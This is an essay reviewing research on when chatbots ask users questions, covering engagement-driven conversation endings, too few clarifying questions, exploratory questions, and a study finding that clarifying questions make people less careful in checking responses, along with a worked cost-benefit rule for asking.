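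Vecchione and colleagues argue that companies harm users' well-being by optimizing chatbots for engagement. Their interviews are good evidence of how users experience the endings, but users cannot know why a company trained its chatbot a certain way. The researchers acknowledge that some of the features they criticize may have emerged from training. The sample is also small, and people who volunteer for such a study may think about their chatbot use more than most.

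Vecchione and colleagues think companies' intent matters less than whether they foresee the effects and correct them. They recommend letting users set their own stopping points and making chatbots wind down when a conversation becomes long or repetitive. Both would help whatever the companies' motives are.

### Too few questions before the answer

When people talk, they keep checking that they understand each other by asking what someone meant, repeating a detail or saying "right". Researchers call this *grounding*. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Shaikh and colleagues that language models do this far less than people and tend to carry on as if both sides already understood each other. For example, a user who asks for a hotel in Paris may get a confident recommendation based on a guess about the budget.

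Research cited by Andukuri and colleagues links training on human preferences to fewer follow-up questions. One likely reason is that people usually judge a reply as soon as they see it. At that point, a complete answer looks more useful than a question, even if the answer depends on a guess that later proves wrong.

A closing offer such as "Want me to find somewhere cheaper?" doesn't replace a question about the budget, because the assistant has already guessed the budget by then. An assistant can therefore have a question rate close to 100% and still hardly ever ask for information it needs.

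Telling a model to ask only when necessary may not keep it from asking too many questions. In a small test, Borah and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 80 messages that earlier assistants had answered without asking a question, although one might have helped. When told to answer directly, the model included a question in 7.5% of its replies. When told to ask if needed, it did so in 96.2%, almost as often as when it was explicitly encouraged to ask exploratory questions (97.5%). The high rate was partly justified, because the researchers had picked messages that seemed to invite questions. But when people rated questions written for similar messages, they found only a minority clearly useful.

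### What assistants ask about

Borah and colleagues' detailed counts suggest that their range of 17% to 28% for exploratory questions is too low for most of the four collections. Their software extracted about 310,000 apparent questions, and a language model then rejected 24% of them because they were not addressed to the user. Many were, for example, lines of dialogue in a story or items in a quiz. The percentages in the detailed counts still include the rejected items in the total, but the last column of the table leaves them out.

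| Collection | Apparent questions | Real questions to the user | Exploratory, as a share of apparent questions | Exploratory, as a share of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 75,543 | 50,989 | 26.2% | 38.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 202,552 | 159,918 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| ShareGPT | 28,110 | 21,462 | 22.0% | 28.8% |
| OASST1 (people wrote the replies) | 3,704 | 3,116 | 23.7% | 28.1% |

Most real questions were still about practical details or whether to continue. The exploratory ones were usually about missing information, causes or further possibilities. Assistants rarely asked users to examine their own assumptions or to imagine someone else's point of view.

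The share of questions that were exploratory varied widely among the older models in these collections. It was about 54% for GPT-4, compared with 20% for a small version of Llama 2. People used the models for different purposes, so the comparison isn't a fair ranking, but it shows how much a collection's overall share depends on which models it contains. Current assistants could be well outside this range.

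In the researchers' matched comparison, a language model judged users' next messages to be curious more often after exploratory questions than after ordinary ones. The difference was between 9.5 and 13.7 percentage points in the three collections of chats with language models. But even after matching, the WildChat replies with exploratory questions were much longer than the others, by about 0.8 standard deviations, and the extra material could have prompted some of the curiosity.

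The effect may also be brief. When the researchers followed users for five messages, using a broader definition of curiosity, they found no clear difference at any point. The immediate effect seemed to be largest for users whose previous message already showed curiosity. An exploratory question may therefore help someone who is already interested but do little for someone who just wants an answer.

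### When people want to be asked

In the human study, 50 participants made 230 judgments about how an assistant should respond to messages. Each time, they saw a direct answer, an ordinary question and an exploratory one. In one example, a user was thinking about changing careers but feared regretting it. The direct answer was to compare finances, interests and opportunities. The ordinary question was whether the user would like a straightforward answer. The exploratory question was which parts of the current job would be hardest to give up, and what the user hoped a new career would make possible.

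Participants most often preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural, but they more often chose the exploratory question as the response that would make them want to continue the chat.

Participants were less open to questions when the user wanted an explanation than when the message concerned a personal dilemma, creative work or research. They preferred questions about goals and assumptions to questions about causes.

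Borah and colleagues counted an exploratory question as useful if it made people curious, seemed acceptable to ask and was not a burden. At least two participants had to agree, and they had to make up at least two thirds of those who judged the question. Of 93 questions, 18 met this standard, 39 were clearly not useful, and participants reached no consensus on the other 36. Fewer than a third of the questions with a clear verdict were useful, even though the researchers had mostly chosen messages where a question seemed promising.

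The design may have biased the results against questions, because participants had to choose between an answer and a question, while a real assistant can give both. Some people might have liked the career advice best if it had ended with the question about what would be hardest to give up. On the other hand, the answers came from older models in the original chats, while a newer model wrote the questions, so answers from a current assistant might have won by more.

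Borah and colleagues' participants welcomed questions about personal dilemmas, among other topics, but Vecchione and colleagues' participants, who used chatbots for emotional support, described overthinking such dilemmas. The difference may be due to the number of questions. Borah and colleagues' participants judged one question at a time, whereas the diaries in the other study recorded sessions of up to four hours. A question that helps someone think about leaving a job may be harmful if the assistant keeps asking similar ones all evening.

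### A good question can make people less careful

Clarifying questions are easier to defend than closing offers, because the answers can improve the response. But Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions also change how carefully people check the response. They randomly assigned 180 people to an assistant that answered immediately or one that asked two questions first. Each person completed three of six everyday tasks, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York.

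Every task involved three smaller decisions, each with a fixed requirement and a preference that the user had not yet stated. In one task, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but the user could install it personally or hire someone. The assistant asked about the preferences for two of the three decisions, then gave a response that followed the user's choices. Each person saw three responses, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that the user could install personally, as requested, but that would take two weeks to arrive. People could find the mistake by comparing the response with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

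| Average result | Answered immediately | Asked two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Time spent evaluating it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
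| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions made people more satisfied and less careful, so they accepted more of both the correct and the faulty responses. They did not become noticeably worse at telling the two apart. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty responses was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because responses after the questions matched what people had said they wanted, while the other group got options chosen at random. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of responses to 11%. The design cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer, and a real assistant would usually both ask questions and tailor its answer.

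Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong. The questions raised acceptance by 15 points for correct responses and 13 points for faulty ones. Suppose that accepting a faulty response does five times as much harm as needlessly changing a correct one. If a share f of responses are faulty, the harm outweighs the benefit when:

5 × 0.13 × f > 0.15 × (1 − f)

This is true when more than about 19% of responses are faulty, and in the experiment two thirds were. An assistant that rarely makes mistakes could therefore ask questions with little harm overall, although people would be more likely to miss the mistakes it did make.

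People were also more likely to accept a mistake if it was in a decision the assistant had asked about. After answering questions, they accepted 60% of responses with such a mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake was in the other decision, which is close to the 39% for people who had answered no questions. They also identified mistakes less often in the decisions they had been asked about, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. They may have felt that the topics they had discussed were settled. In the lock example, the assistant had followed their preference, so they may not have checked the delivery date.

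People's general trust in the assistant did not change significantly, so a survey about trust could miss the effect. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants should run extra checks on the parts of a response that depend on the user's answers. No one in the experiment had to live in the apartment or wait for the lock, and people may check more carefully when their own money is at stake.

### When should an assistant ask?

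These findings suggest a simple rule: ask when the expected gain from the answer is greater than the cost of interrupting. Suppose the assistant's best guess about a missing detail has a probability p of being right, a wrong guess would cost the user L seconds, and answering the question would take c seconds. The assistant should ask if:

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a user wants a cover letter translated into Portuguese but does not say whether it is for Brazil or Portugal. The assistant estimates an 80% chance that it is for Brazil. If it guesses wrong, the user will lose five minutes noticing the problem, requesting another translation and reading it. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 300 seconds, or 60 seconds. Answering a question takes 15 seconds, so the assistant should ask.

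If the user has already mentioned that the employer is in Lisbon, the assistant can be 99% sure that the letter is for Portugal. The expected loss from guessing falls to 3 seconds, and the question would be redundant. With these times, asking is worthwhile only if the assistant is less than 95% sure.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests another way that asking can lose time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the translation contains some other mistake, which would lose the user ten minutes if missed. If answering a question makes the user 13 percentage points more likely to accept a faulty translation, asking adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.13 × 600, or about 8 seconds, bringing the total time lost by asking to 23 seconds. The question about Brazil or Portugal is still worth asking, but the assistant should now ask only if it is less than about 92% sure.

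The same method applies to a closing offer. Reading "Want me to check the original for typos too?" takes about 3 seconds. If one user in twenty accepts and saves two minutes, the average gain is 6 seconds, so the offer is worth making. If those who accept would have asked anyway, the offer saves them perhaps ten seconds of typing. The average gain is then half a second, which is less than the reading time, so the assistant should leave the offer out.

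The gain from asking also depends on what else the assistant could do. It could translate the letter for Brazil and say so in the first line. Reading the note takes 3 seconds, and a user who needs the other version can request it in 30. The expected time is 3 + 0.2 × 30, or 9 seconds, which is less than asking would take. For many everyday requests, stating an assumption will be better than asking a question or guessing silently.

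This works only if the user can correct the assumption in time. If the assistant also submits the job application, the user sees the note too late. A wrong submission might take an hour to fix, so even if the assistant is 99% sure, the expected loss is 36 seconds (1% of an hour), and it should ask before submitting.
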